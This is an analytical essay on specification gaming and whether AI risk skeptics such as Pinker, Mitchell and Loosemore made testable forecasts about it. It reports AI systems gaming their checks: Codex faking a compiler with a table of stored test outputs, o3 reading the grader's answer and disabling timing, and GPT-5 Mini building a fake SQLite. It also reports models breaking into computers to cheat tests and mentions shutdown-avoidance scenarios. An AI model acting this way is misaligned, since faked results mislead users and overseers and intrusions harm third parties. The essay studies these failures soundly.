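# Did prominent AI risk skeptics make testable predictions about specification gaming?

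## What is specification gaming, and what would count as a forecast about it?

Specification gaming is behaviour by which an artificial intelligence (AI) system meets its stated objective, or earns a high score on it, in a way that its designers did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student who gets good marks by copying a classmate's homework instead of learning the material. By then they had collected around 60 examples from AI research. Many researchers call the same behaviour "reward hacking" when the score is a training reward or comes from a test grader.

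Specification gaming matters outside engineering because, since the early 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists have warned that a very capable machine with a slightly wrong objective could do enormous harm in pursuing it. Several well-known scientists were unconvinced, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. They replied, in different ways, that capable machines would not pursue absurd goals, that designers would build in safeguards, or that engineers would catch faulty systems in testing. These replies concern what machines and engineers will do, so it may be possible to check them against what machines and engineers have done since. That depends on exactly what the skeptics said and on what a statement must contain to count as a prediction.

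### A boat that did not finish the race

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Their team was training agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. One of the training games was CoastRunners, a boat race. Most people who play it think the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The team assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal racing benchmark.

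The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

The learning algorithm had worked, because circling the lagoon can score more than finishing the race. Suppose the course holds N targets of equal value and a boat on the normal route hits each of them once. A boat that finishes collects at most N targets. A boat in the lagoon collects three per lap for as long as the game runs, so it pulls ahead after N/3 laps. Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a "shaping reward", an intermediate reward that should guide the learner towards the final goal. Shaping is harmless if it is potential-based,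 meaning the designer assigns every position a value and the agent's reward for each move is the change in value. A boat that returned to where it started would then get no net reward (leaving aside any discount on later rewards), but the points for targets are not potential-based, so they add up with every lap.

Clark and Amodei suggested letting the agent imitate human players, adding human feedback on its behaviour, or training it on many similar games so that it could infer a "common sense" reward. They also pointed out that these remedies could fail. An agent might learn from racing games that leaving the road matters little, then apply that lesson where it matters a great deal. Human feedback can also be gamed. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand, trained on human judgements of whether it had grasped an object, that learned to hover between the object and the camera.

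### A compiler that did not compile

The boat agent was a small system that learned one game from a single number, but the same pattern also appears in newer systems that read instructions in English and write large programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks for coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise software with little human help. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests. A second, hidden set required nothing beyond the specification but combined features that the visible tests checked one at a time. A correct program should pass both sets, so *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

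One task was to build a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through GCC, a compiler already on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" computed a short fingerprint of each input file, looked it up in the table, and emitted code that printed the stored output instead of translating the program. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

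An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Codex was working inside AIDE, a search program that decides which attempts to keep and develop. AIDE compares attempts by their visible test scores, and it chose the lookup table. Any procedure that keeps the higher-scoring attempt would have done the same, so the choice can be explained without assuming ill will in the machine.

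Exploits this blatant were rare in the study. Much more often, the agents wrote programs whose features worked individually but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this 65-point gap as reward hacking, although they also write that the agent was not hacking deliberately. Their classification seems debatable, since such a program may simply be mediocre, and a skeptic could fairly refuse to call it gaming. Anyone who forecasts that gaming will be common or rare has to decide beforehand whether such programs count.

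### Three failures that look alike

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives a working definition of specification gaming as an action that developers or users did not intend and that the evaluation function scores highly. Requiring both conditions excludes ordinary blunders, which score poorly, and successes that developers or users intended.

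Joar Skalse and his co-authors gave the idea a mathematical form in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022). Call any rule for choosing actions a policy. Let V(π) stand for how much of the designers' real aim a policy π achieves on average, and S(π) for its average score. The score is hackable if two policies π and π′ exist such that

S(π′) > S(π) and V(π′) < V(π).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the real outcome worse. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose partly at random, this is impossible only if the score ranks policies exactly as the real aim does, or if one of the two rates every policy the same. The theorem establishes when such a pair of policies exists, but not whether training will find π′, how often it will do so, or whether anyone will notice in time, so a skeptic can accept it in full.

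Public argument tends to confuse specification gaming with two related problems. The first is misunderstanding an instruction, as a household robot would if it heard "clear the table" and threw away the plates. Better language skills fix that kind of mistake, and AI systems' language skills have clearly improved. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the boat agent close to this class because the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was gaming anything. Strictly speaking, though, the boat agent had only a score and no instruction to misunderstand.

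Other systems represent the instruction correctly but pursue the score anyway. METR asked o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. o3's code searched the running test program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also switched off the synchronisation step that the timing depended on, so the routine appeared almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably judged its exploits to be in line with what users wanted.

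A model's answer after the fact is imperfect evidence of what guided its action. METR acknowledges that a model might treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. A case in *SysAdmin* (2026) partly addresses the timing problem, because the model wrote down its reasoning before it acted. When GPT-5 Mini could not compile the database program SQLite, it wrote that it would read the test file "to craft a wrapper that satisfies its checks", and then built a fake SQLite that gave the expected replies.

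Pursuing a correctly understood goal by harmful means is a separate problem. For example, a robot might fetch coffee exactly as its owner wishes, but disable its own off switch on the way because it can't fetch coffee without power. The robot has the right objective, but it does damage by pursuing an instrumental goal, which is a goal it pursues only because it helps with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that many intelligent agents are likely to try to stay in operation and keep their present goals, because doing so would help with almost any final goal. He called this "instrumental convergence".

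A single incident can combine these failures. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes how OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other victims in July 2026. The models broke into other people's computers, apparently to cheat for a higher score on tests they were taking. Rogero's survey comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long sided with those who worry about AI risk.

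These distinctions determine which evidence is relevant to which argument. Pinker and Mitchell have each argued, in some form, that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to follow an order to an absurd end. That argument bears most directly on misunderstanding. If anything, the o3 case shows that capable models read instructions correctly. But it challenges the further inference that a machine that understands what we meant will therefore do it. Only skeptics who rely on that inference need to explain the o3 case.

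### The literal-goal scenarios and their critics

The skeptics were mostly answering thought experiments about literal-goal scenarios, in which a powerful AI pursues a badly chosen goal to an absurd and harmful end. The standard example dates to 2003, when Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paper clips and which turns first the earth and then parts of space into paper-clip factories. In his version, the cause is a big mistake by well-meaning programmers in designing the goal system, not a careless order taken too literally, as popular retellings often have it. The same essay suggests asking a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request, which would lower the risk from clumsy wording. So the objection that a clever machine would understand what people meant does not rule out the original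 scenario, unless that understanding would also change what the machine pursues.

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so a brilliant machine and a dim one could both want nearly anything. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can be used for counting sand grains as well as for medicine. In a footnote, he limits the thesis to logical possibility, so it does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence some particular goal. Nor does it imply that anyone will build a paper-clip machine. Predicting a catastrophe requires the further assumptions that designers will choose the wrong objective, that the system will be powerful enough for this to matter, and that nobody will correct it in time. Most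 of the dispute with the skeptics is over these assumptions.

A skeptic, in this dispute, is a researcher or public intellectual who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong objective. A skeptic can still fear what AI will do to jobs, elections or war, and can agree that today's systems game their tests. Someone who thinks only that powerful AI is far off does not count, because that is a claim about timing. Pinker, LeCun, Mitchell and Brooks are included because each publicly addressed the possibility of AI pursuing the wrong objective and gave reasons why it would not lead to disaster.

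### What a forecast has to contain

To turn "AI systems will not pursue foolish goals" into a prediction, the speaker would have to name the kind of system, the observation, the direction or rate, and the date or condition. This invented claim names all four: "On a public benchmark of 100 long programming tasks, coding agents on sale at the end of 2027 that can correctly restate each task will fake the tests in no more than 1 run in 100." It would still need a rule for what counts as faking, for instance that two reviewers independently find code that recognises the tests and does not do the task.

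This demand draws on Karl Popper, who argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that an empirical statement must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. A dry day would contradict "It will rain here tomorrow", but no observation could contradict "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow". Popper used this criterion to distinguish empirical science from everything else, and he did not regard everything else as nonsense. An unfalsifiable statement can be meaningful, interesting and even correct, although no experiment will show that it is correct.

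Actual cases are messier, because a hypothesis is never tested alone. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment also tests assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and the rest of the theory, so a failed prediction doesn't show which part is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's laws, astronomers kept the laws and posited another planet, Neptune, which they found in 1846. They tried the same move when Mercury strayed from its predicted path, but nobody ever found the planet they posited, Vulcan. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science writing after Popper, drew a practical rule from such episodes. Protecting a theory with a new assumption is respectable if the assumption predicts something new, but a theory is degenerating if its new assumptions only ever explain away the last failure.

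The AI debate has many assumptions of this sort. A skeptic who meets a case of gaming can reply that the system was not really intelligent, that the test was too artificial, or that the developers had not yet tried hard to prevent it. Any of these may be right, but the amended claim can be tested only if it implies something about future cases. If a skeptic says that models do this in puzzle-like tests but will not do it when working on paying customers' code, people can check that code. The reply that the system was not really intelligent can't be tested unless it comes with a way to recognise real intelligence beforehand. People who worry about AI risk can likewise explain any run of good behaviour by saying that the machine was biding its time.

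Conditional claims raise a related difficulty. "If a machine reaches human-level understanding, it will not game its objective" cannot turn out false until a machine reaches that level. A claim can reasonably wait decades for its condition to be met, but the problem arises when nobody can tell whether it has been. A claim about machines that can explain what their users want had no test cases in 2016 and arguably has many now. But a claim about "truly" intelligent machines may never have one, because the person making it can raise the standard each time a machine meets it.

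Forecasters use the clairvoyance test to check whether a forecast is clear enough to be judged. They imagine a clairvoyant who sees every future event perfectly but has no judgement and cannot ask what the speaker meant. A forecast passes if she could say whether it came true. The benchmark claim passes when combined with its rule for faking. The claim "AI systems will not pursue foolish goals" fails because she would have to ask which systems it covers and by whose standards the goals are foolish.

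### How much a result can count

Between a forecast that one result would refute and a statement that no result could touch lies a wide middle ground, and there a little arithmetic helps. Let C be a claim and E an observation. The likelihood ratio is

P(E | C) / P(E | not C),

the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds on C after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio far from 1 moves a reasonable person a long way, and a ratio of 1 moves nobody.

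Suppose reviewers checking the invented benchmark claim find at least 5 fakes in the 100 runs. If the true rate were 1 in 100, chance alone would produce such a result about 3 times in 1,000. Reviewers make mistakes, so this example uses a generous 5 percent. If the claim is false, the true rate might be 2 percent or 40 percent, so the example uses a 60 percent probability of 5 or more fakes. Defenders of the vague claim that a truly intelligent machine would never do anything so foolish can hold that no agent now on sale is truly intelligent. They would therefore give this result almost the same probability as their opponents do, say 58 percent against 60. The table shows how the result would affect a reader who starts out 80 percent sure of each claim. All the probabilities are made up for illustration.

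| Claim | P(5 or more fakes), claim true | P(5 or more fakes), claim false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after 5 or more fakes | Belief after fewer than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp: at most 1 run in 100 | 5% | 60% | 0.08 | 25% | 90% |
| Vague: a truly intelligent machine would not | 58% | 60% | 0.97 | 79% | 81% |

A bad result cuts the odds on the sharp claim by a factor of twelve, from 4 to 1 in favour to 3 to 1 against, so someone who was confident in it should now doubt it. The odds on the vague claim barely fall. People tend to overlook that a good result would barely raise them either, so the vague claim's defenders can't cite one as support.

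The ratio also depends on what the other side expects. A skeptic who thinks that only stupid machines behave absurdly would have expected the CoastRunners boat agent to circle its lagoon about as strongly as someone worried about AI risk would, so the case does little to decide between their views. A useful test needs an outcome that the two sides predict differently.

Essayists seldom give probabilities, and readers often have to work out what an argument implies. A derived forecast is a testable statement that the skeptic did not make but that a fair reader can draw from the argument. Derived forecasts are useful but weaker evidence than stated ones, because the reader chose the system and the threshold, possibly after seeing the results, and the skeptic may have good reason to reject the reader's interpretation.

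Statements about specification gaming can then go on a scale of four steps, according to how far they expose themselves to evidence.

1. A conceptual claim concerns what is possible or what follows from what. The orthogonality thesis is one, by Bostrom's own footnote. Counterarguments can hurt it, but the behaviour of any particular machine hardly can.
2. An implied direction leads one to expect more or less of something, without saying how much or by when. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that specification problems would probably become more challenging as AI systems became more capable. A long decline in gaming among better models would tell against them, though a single result would not. The wording also leaves room for dispute: Rogero finds that more capable models game in more sophisticated ways, but finds mixed results on whether they do it more often.
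3. A conditional forecast names a system and an observation, and says what will happen once a recognisable condition holds. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and hidden tests, in the worst tenth of runs, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. Anyone who extends that line to longer programs has made a conditional forecast (a loose one, since length explained only about a fifth of the variation). Clark and Amodei's remark that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from circling has the same form, though the word "might" takes away much of its force.
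4. A dated and measurable forecast adds a deadline and a threshold, and passes the clairvoyance test. The invented benchmark claim is of this kind.

A statement's place on the scale is unrelated to whether it is true. A low place also does not identify the speaker as a skeptic, since every real example in the list comes from someone who takes the problem seriously. A skeptic may reasonably answer a worried person's conceptual claim with another conceptual claim, but then neither can cite a benchmark score as proof that they were right.

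## Does "a truly intelligent machine would know better" predict anything?

A common objection to the paper-clip scenario is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be too clever to fill it with paper clips. Steven Pinker gave the objection its best-known form in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and repeated it in an essay in *Possible Minds* (2019). Melanie Mitchell, Richard Loosemore of Wells College, and the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued something similar on different grounds. All of them make claims about what intelligence is. Whether those claims also imply anything about how AI systems will behave depends on how much each writer includes in the definition of intelligence.

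### A machine both brilliant and stupid

In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker describes several scenarios in which an AI takes its goal literally. One AI, told to keep the water level behind a dam steady, floods a town. Another, given the goal of human happiness, puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they depend on two premises he considers absurd. The first, a claim about engineers, is that people able to design an all-powerful machine would give it control of the universe without testing it. The second is that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

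His case against the brilliant but blundering machine can be set out in five steps.

1. To cause the disaster, the machine needs extraordinary intelligence.
2. Intelligence includes the ability to interpret what a speaker intends and the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals.
3. A machine with extraordinary intelligence therefore has both abilities.
4. A machine with both abilities would not flood a town to keep a water level steady.
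5. So the scenario needs a machine that is extraordinarily intelligent and also isn't.

Pinker states step 2 outright. He writes that weighing conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an add-on that engineers might forget to install. He says the same of reading a speaker's intentions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes almost identical sentences from the book (Aaronson, in *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now*). A newspaper essay that Pinker adapted from the book omits step 2 and keeps only the contrast between the brilliant machine and the imbecilic one. That version is weaker because a combination of brilliance and imbecility can be odd without being impossible.

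Step 3 is hard to reconcile with another part of the 2019 essay, where Pinker describes intelligence as a "contraption of gadgets", a set of modules that each hold knowledge about some domain. He doubts that "general intelligence" is even a coherent idea, and he calls the AI systems of the time idiot savants. But if the gadgets come separately, a machine could be superb at chemistry and hopeless at reading people, which is the combination he wants to exclude. He could reasonably reply that a machine that took over the world would have to get past many people, and could hardly do that without a good idea of what they think and want. So a machine dangerous enough for the scenario would probably understand us, whether or not every intelligent machine must.

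### Knowing what people meant, and wanting it

The problem is step 4, which Nick Bostrom had answered in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), before Pinker published either version. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of part of the book, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile and which does so by interfering with their facial muscles. According to the summary, Bostrom's answer is that the AI would know what its designers had meant, but its goal is to make people smile. Doing what the designers had in mind when they wrote that goal is a different goal, which nobody gave it. Defenders of the scenarios often shorten this to the remark that the machine would know but wouldn't care.

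A little arithmetic shows how knowing and caring come apart. Suppose the dam controller compares its plans by the rule

score = L − w × H,

where L is how well a plan holds the water level, H is the harm to the town, and w is the weight that the controller gives to harm. One plan opens the floodgates at once, with L = 10 and H = 8. Another releases the water slowly, with L = 9 and H = 0. If w is 1, the plans score 2 and 9, and the town is safe. If w is 0, they score 10 and 9, and the controller floods the town. More intelligence would give the controller better estimates of L and H and more plans to choose from, but it would leave w where it was. A controller with w = 0 could predict every drowning, and could explain correctly that its owners would be horrified. It could also be excellent at satisfying conflicting goals. It just has only one goal, so nothing conflicts.

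Pinker's own example fits this reply better than it fits his rebuttal. In his telling, the machine at the dam floods the town "not caring about the people who drowned". That describes indifference, but a few lines later he dismisses the scenario as a case of misunderstanding.

He also accepts the premise that the reply depends on. Earlier in the essay, while arguing against the different fear that a clever machine would want to dominate us, he writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. This comes close to the orthogonality thesis. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017), Émile Torres quotes a 2015 version of the same remark and replies that the danger doesn't require a wish to dominate, just as builders wipe out ant colonies to make room for houses without feeling anything about ants.

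Aaronson sees a tension between the two halves of Pinker's position. If motivation is wholly separate from intelligence, he asks, why couldn't a vast intelligence work towards goals that look insane to us? Clever people have certainly pursued base or bizarre goals. Aaronson does not himself rank AI as humanity's most pressing problem, because he thinks several more ordinary threats are much closer.

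The two halves are consistent if Pinker means that engineers will supply the missing weight, and he does say that engineers design a technology to satisfy many conditions at once. On this reading, good engineering ensures that the conditions are included, and the machine is intelligent enough to understand each one. But the claim about engineering is a prediction about designers, and it gives no reason to think that intelligence would make up for a condition they left out.

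Pinker may have heard the reply before he published. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reports that he explained the distinction between instrumental and final goals during a panel discussion with Pinker in Brussels in October 2017, and that minutes later Pinker made the argument the explanation was meant to forestall (Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*). This account comes from one hostile participant. Still, Pinker's 2019 essay does not address the possibility that a machine understands and doesn't care.

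The reply is harder to defend when the machine takes its instructions in ordinary language. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* imagines ordering an AI to make ten paper clips and then stop, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. If the AI can't understand the restriction, the commenter argues, there is no reason to think it can understand "make ten paper clips" either. This is a good argument against expecting a machine to take language too literally. But the commenter concedes that designers don't specify an AI's original goals in English. A machine follows English instructions because of its design or training, either of which could contain the faulty objective. For instance, if its training rewarded a test score, the machine might understand the instruction perfectly and still pursue the score.

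Designers also can't leave the problem for the machine to solve once it is smarter, because they have to settle what it cares about before it is clever enough to advise them. A much cleverer successor might be able to identify exactly what they got wrong, but it would have no reason to correct the error unless the original design made it care about their intentions.

### Values that nobody inserts

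Melanie Mitchell makes a different argument, which avoids the inconsistency that Aaronson sees in Pinker. In her 2019 op-ed, *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, she responds to computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent climate-control system that decides to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell argues that such a machine would combine superhuman abilities with a lack of ordinary common sense, and that people who imagine it underestimate how closely the parts of general intelligence depend on one another.

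She describes human intelligence as a strongly integrated system in which emotions, desires and a sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. She infers that a generally intelligent machine would be similar. Its objectives would develop along with its other qualities as it lived among people, so designers could not easily "insert" or "align" them. In her view, general intelligence also requires common sense, values and social judgment, which would temper how the machine pursued its objectives. Russell's climate controller would therefore be impossible, because it is supposed to be generally intelligent without them.

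The knows-but-doesn't-care reply does not refute this argument, because it assumes that what a machine knows and what it wants are separate parts, which Mitchell denies. In the dam example, she would say that no machine could become good enough at estimating H while its w stayed at zero. But her evidence comes from a single species. Intelligence, emotion and values do occur together in people, but one case cannot show which parts of that combination are necessary and which are accidents of history. Pinker makes the same point about the drive to dominate rivals, which he argues accompanies human reasoning because natural selection put the two together, not because intelligence requires it. If he is right about dominance, anyone who thinks that intelligence does require kindness and common sense has to explain why they are different.

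Humans are also awkward evidence for the conclusion, because a student who copies a classmate's homework has common sense and a lifetime in human society, and knows what the teacher wanted. Mitchell says only that values would "temper" a machine's pursuit of its objectives, and a machine that cheated as often as students do might fit that description.

She writes "I can't prove it, but I believe" before saying that general intelligence can't be isolated from emotions, biases and other apparent shortcomings. She doesn't hedge her sentence about common sense and values, or her estimate that generally intelligent AI will take "many decades, if not centuries". That estimate puts every system now in use outside the scope of her claim, so a chatbot's behaviour, good or bad, would not be evidence for or against it.

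The passage about inserting objectives separates Mitchell from skeptics who expect designers to write good goals into their machines. If a machine acquires its objectives by living among people, engineers can't install a rule against harm in it any more than parents can in a child. This suggests that attempts to write down objectives directly will go badly as systems become more general. But many people who worry about AI risk expect the same thing, so being right about this would hardly favour her view over theirs.

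One passage in the op-ed comes closer to an observable consequence. Mitchell cites Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) whether a thinking computer will be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". People can't use the speed of their own neurons to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking machine might likewise be unable to use the speed of its circuits. Anyone could test this by giving a machine sums, though they would have to decide whether it may use a calculator. The op-ed includes no comparably direct test of whether values come with intelligence.

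### A machine that knows it can be wrong

The most detailed version of the objection came five years before Mitchell's op-ed. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argues that an AI would be logically incoherent if it was supposed to make people happy and decided to do so by drugging them by force. He also quotes a 2006 objection by Bill Hibbard that has nearly the same form as Pinker's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, had imagined an AI that filled the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles because its goal was defined by a program trained to recognise smiling faces. Hibbard replied that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a picture from a face.

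Loosemore also argues that a superintelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague at the edges, that new information can overturn its conclusions, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it often has to cut its reasoning short. Suppose the programmers tell it that its plan for the dopamine drip conflicts with what they intended and results from a design error. The scenario continues only if the machine replies, in effect, that it doesn't care. Loosemore calls the assumption behind that reply the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argues that a machine that knew it was fallible but still treated its conclusions as beyond question would contradict itself, and that no coherent intelligence could tolerate that.

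*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum reply to Loosemore, distinguishes a machine's confidence in its beliefs from its confidence in its goal. A machine might be uncertain about all its beliefs and still have no way to regard its goal as mistaken. Suppose its goal is to bring people's brain chemistry as close as possible to a pattern extracted from training data. When the programmers protest, the machine may believe everything they say, but their protest is no evidence that the dopamine drip fails to produce the pattern. If its goal were instead to do what the programmers want, the same protest would be excellent evidence that the plan was wrong. Loosemore's contradiction is real for a machine with this second kind of goal, but intelligence alone doesn't determine which kind a machine has.

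Loosemore might answer that designers could easily add what he calls checking code, a part of the program that compares each plan with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this and worried that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult its programmers would rewire them before consulting them. He says it would do so only if its designers had ranked efficiency above everything else, and that they could easily rank it lower. He may be right, but the safety in this answer comes from the designers' ranking, and the machine's intelligence would not correct a bad one.

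Unlike Pinker and Mitchell, Loosemore also says what would happen if someone built the dangerous kind of machine, a human-level AI that stores its knowledge and goals as explicit logical statements and acts to maximise a calculated value. He thinks it would most likely detect the contradiction in its design immediately and change itself to become safe, though in the longer version he says only that it would become "less unstable, and (probably) safer". It would turn itself into what he calls a "swarm relaxation" system, in which many small elements adjust to one another to satisfy many weak constraints, so no single goal statement can ruin everything. He says that about seven billion intelligences of this kind already exist, since he counts every human as one, and that there are none of the logical kind.

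By that count, nobody had built the machine his prediction was about, and nobody seems likely to, since today's leading systems are neural networks, which he regarded as closer to the swarm design. His view might imply that neural networks will be sensible about goals. He could reply that today's systems don't test this, because he also wrote that neural networks had served only as subsystems and that nobody had yet built a whole intelligence on the swarm principle. A neural network can also still be controlled by a single number. For example, the search program that kept Codex's fake compiler compared the attempts only by their visible test scores.

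### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Loosemore complained that his opponents had replaced the everyday meaning of intelligence with a technical one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this complaint into an argument about logical validity. They reduce the standard case for catastrophe to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the premises can both be true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first requires general intelligence, the wide-ranging human kind, because the machine must escape all control. The second is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the skill at fitting means to ends that Bostrom had in mind. Since the premises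 are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

Müller and Cannon imagine a successor to AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. Those who fear such a machine suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Both ideas require it to think about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't then also conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals, and the two ask why a machine that exceeds people in every respect wouldn't do the same.

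Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine could certainly reflect but would seldom change its mind. To compare two goals it needs a standard, and the standard it has is its present goal. A paper-clip machine that wondered whether to protect ecosystems instead would keep its goal whenever

E(paper clips | keep the goal) > E(paper clips | switch),

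where E stands for the expected number. That will nearly always hold. Häggström's exception is a deal in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy the paper-clip machine if it keeps its goal and offers a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paper clips if it switches. Even then it would switch for the sake of paper clips. As for the moral thoughts that the Go machine seems unable to reach, Häggström says that it could consider them all but would reject some as false. If "negative utility" means fewer wins to this machine, then killing everyone has none, provided that the number of wins stays the same.

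This depends on whether there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who understood them. Kant thought that better reasoning brings better moral motivation, and Hume denied it. Müller and Cannon recognise that their opponents could side with Hume and add the premise that the machine has moral insight but lacks the motivation to act on it. They object that this premise, a philosophical version of the knows-but-doesn't-care reply, needs its own argument. Häggström leaves some questions about moral realism unsettled.

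The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paper-clip machine couldn't recognise a better goal and adopt it. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paper clips. His answer makes the claim that machines keep their final goals true by definition, so no machine that changed its goal could count against it. A skeptic does the same with the definition of "intelligent" by saying that a machine which games its objective was never truly intelligent.

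Nothing in Müller and Cannon's paper implies that specification gaming will become rarer. They write that highly capable instrumental AI could still do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. They also suggest that a superintelligent being might find some good arguments for the extinction of humanity, so on their view ethical reflection would not guarantee our safety. They end by admitting that they may be wrong and that the risk deserves study.

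A looser argument against orthogonality does at least suggest a prediction. In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski makes what he calls an argument from complex motivations. He says complex minds are likely to have complex motives, which would make a single-minded paper-clip machine improbable. But testing this would require some measure of complexity, and even a machine with many motives might not have human welfare among them.

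The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible, so it can be true even if intelligent machines without good motives are improbable. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people tend to slide from thinking such a mismatch is possible to expecting one. A skeptic can exploit this by claiming that machines that understand us will seldom ignore us, without trying to prove that none could. People could test that claim by counting how often such machines ignore us.

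### Understanding and acting

"A truly intelligent machine would know better" implies two forecasts. The first, about understanding, is that AI systems able to carry out long tasks from written instructions will nearly always recognise what the person wanted, including limits nobody wrote down. The second, about acting, is that when these systems recognise this, they will nearly always keep to it.

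An experiment could separately measure whether a model understands what the user intends and whether it acts on that understanding. Researchers could choose 200 tasks, each with a shortcut that would score well but defeat the purpose. They would ask one copy of the model whether the user would accept each shortcut, and have another copy do the tasks. In an invented example, the first copy answers correctly for 190 tasks, and the second takes the shortcut in 38 of those 190. The model then understood the intention in 95 percent of cases and ignored it in 20 percent of the cases it understood. The total number of shortcuts alone would not show how often the model misunderstood the intention and how often it ignored it. Separate copies are useful because the question might remind a model of what the user wants, but one copy's answer is only indirect evidence of what the other represented while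 it worked.

What such a result would show depends on the meaning of "truly intelligent".

| "Truly intelligent" means that the machine | Forecast about understanding | Forecast about acting |
|---|---|---|
| does well on a list of hard tasks chosen beforehand | testable | testable |
| does that and reads intentions correctly | true by definition | testable |
| does that, reads intentions correctly and acts on them | true by definition | true by definition |

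Under the broadest definition of true intelligence, the 38 shortcuts show only that the model lacked it. Any other result would be just as consistent with the claim, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Pinker's text clearly supports the forecast about understanding, since he explicitly says that intelligence includes reading a speaker's intentions. It supports the forecast about acting only if "conflicting goals" means our goals as well as the machine's, which would make good conduct part of the definition of intelligence. His charge of self-refutation is a conceptual claim, the first step of the four-step scale. The forecast about understanding reaches the second step, an implied direction. It might have reached the third if he had said how to recognise the relevant machines. The essay lists what AI could not yet do in 2019, including any task that required stepwise or abstract reasoning. Agents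 that write long programs from a written specification have plainly passed those limits, so a fair reader can treat them as test cases for understanding, though Pinker never proposed them as tests.

Mitchell's text goes further on how a machine would act, because values would restrain the machine she describes. But she makes values a condition of general intelligence, which puts her claim in the last row of the table. She could turn it into a bold empirical claim, and move it to the first row, by naming an independent test of general intelligence, such as the ability to do most office jobs, and predicting that no machine without humanlike values will ever pass it. As it stands, her account of intelligence is on the first step, and her doubt about inserting objectives is on the second.

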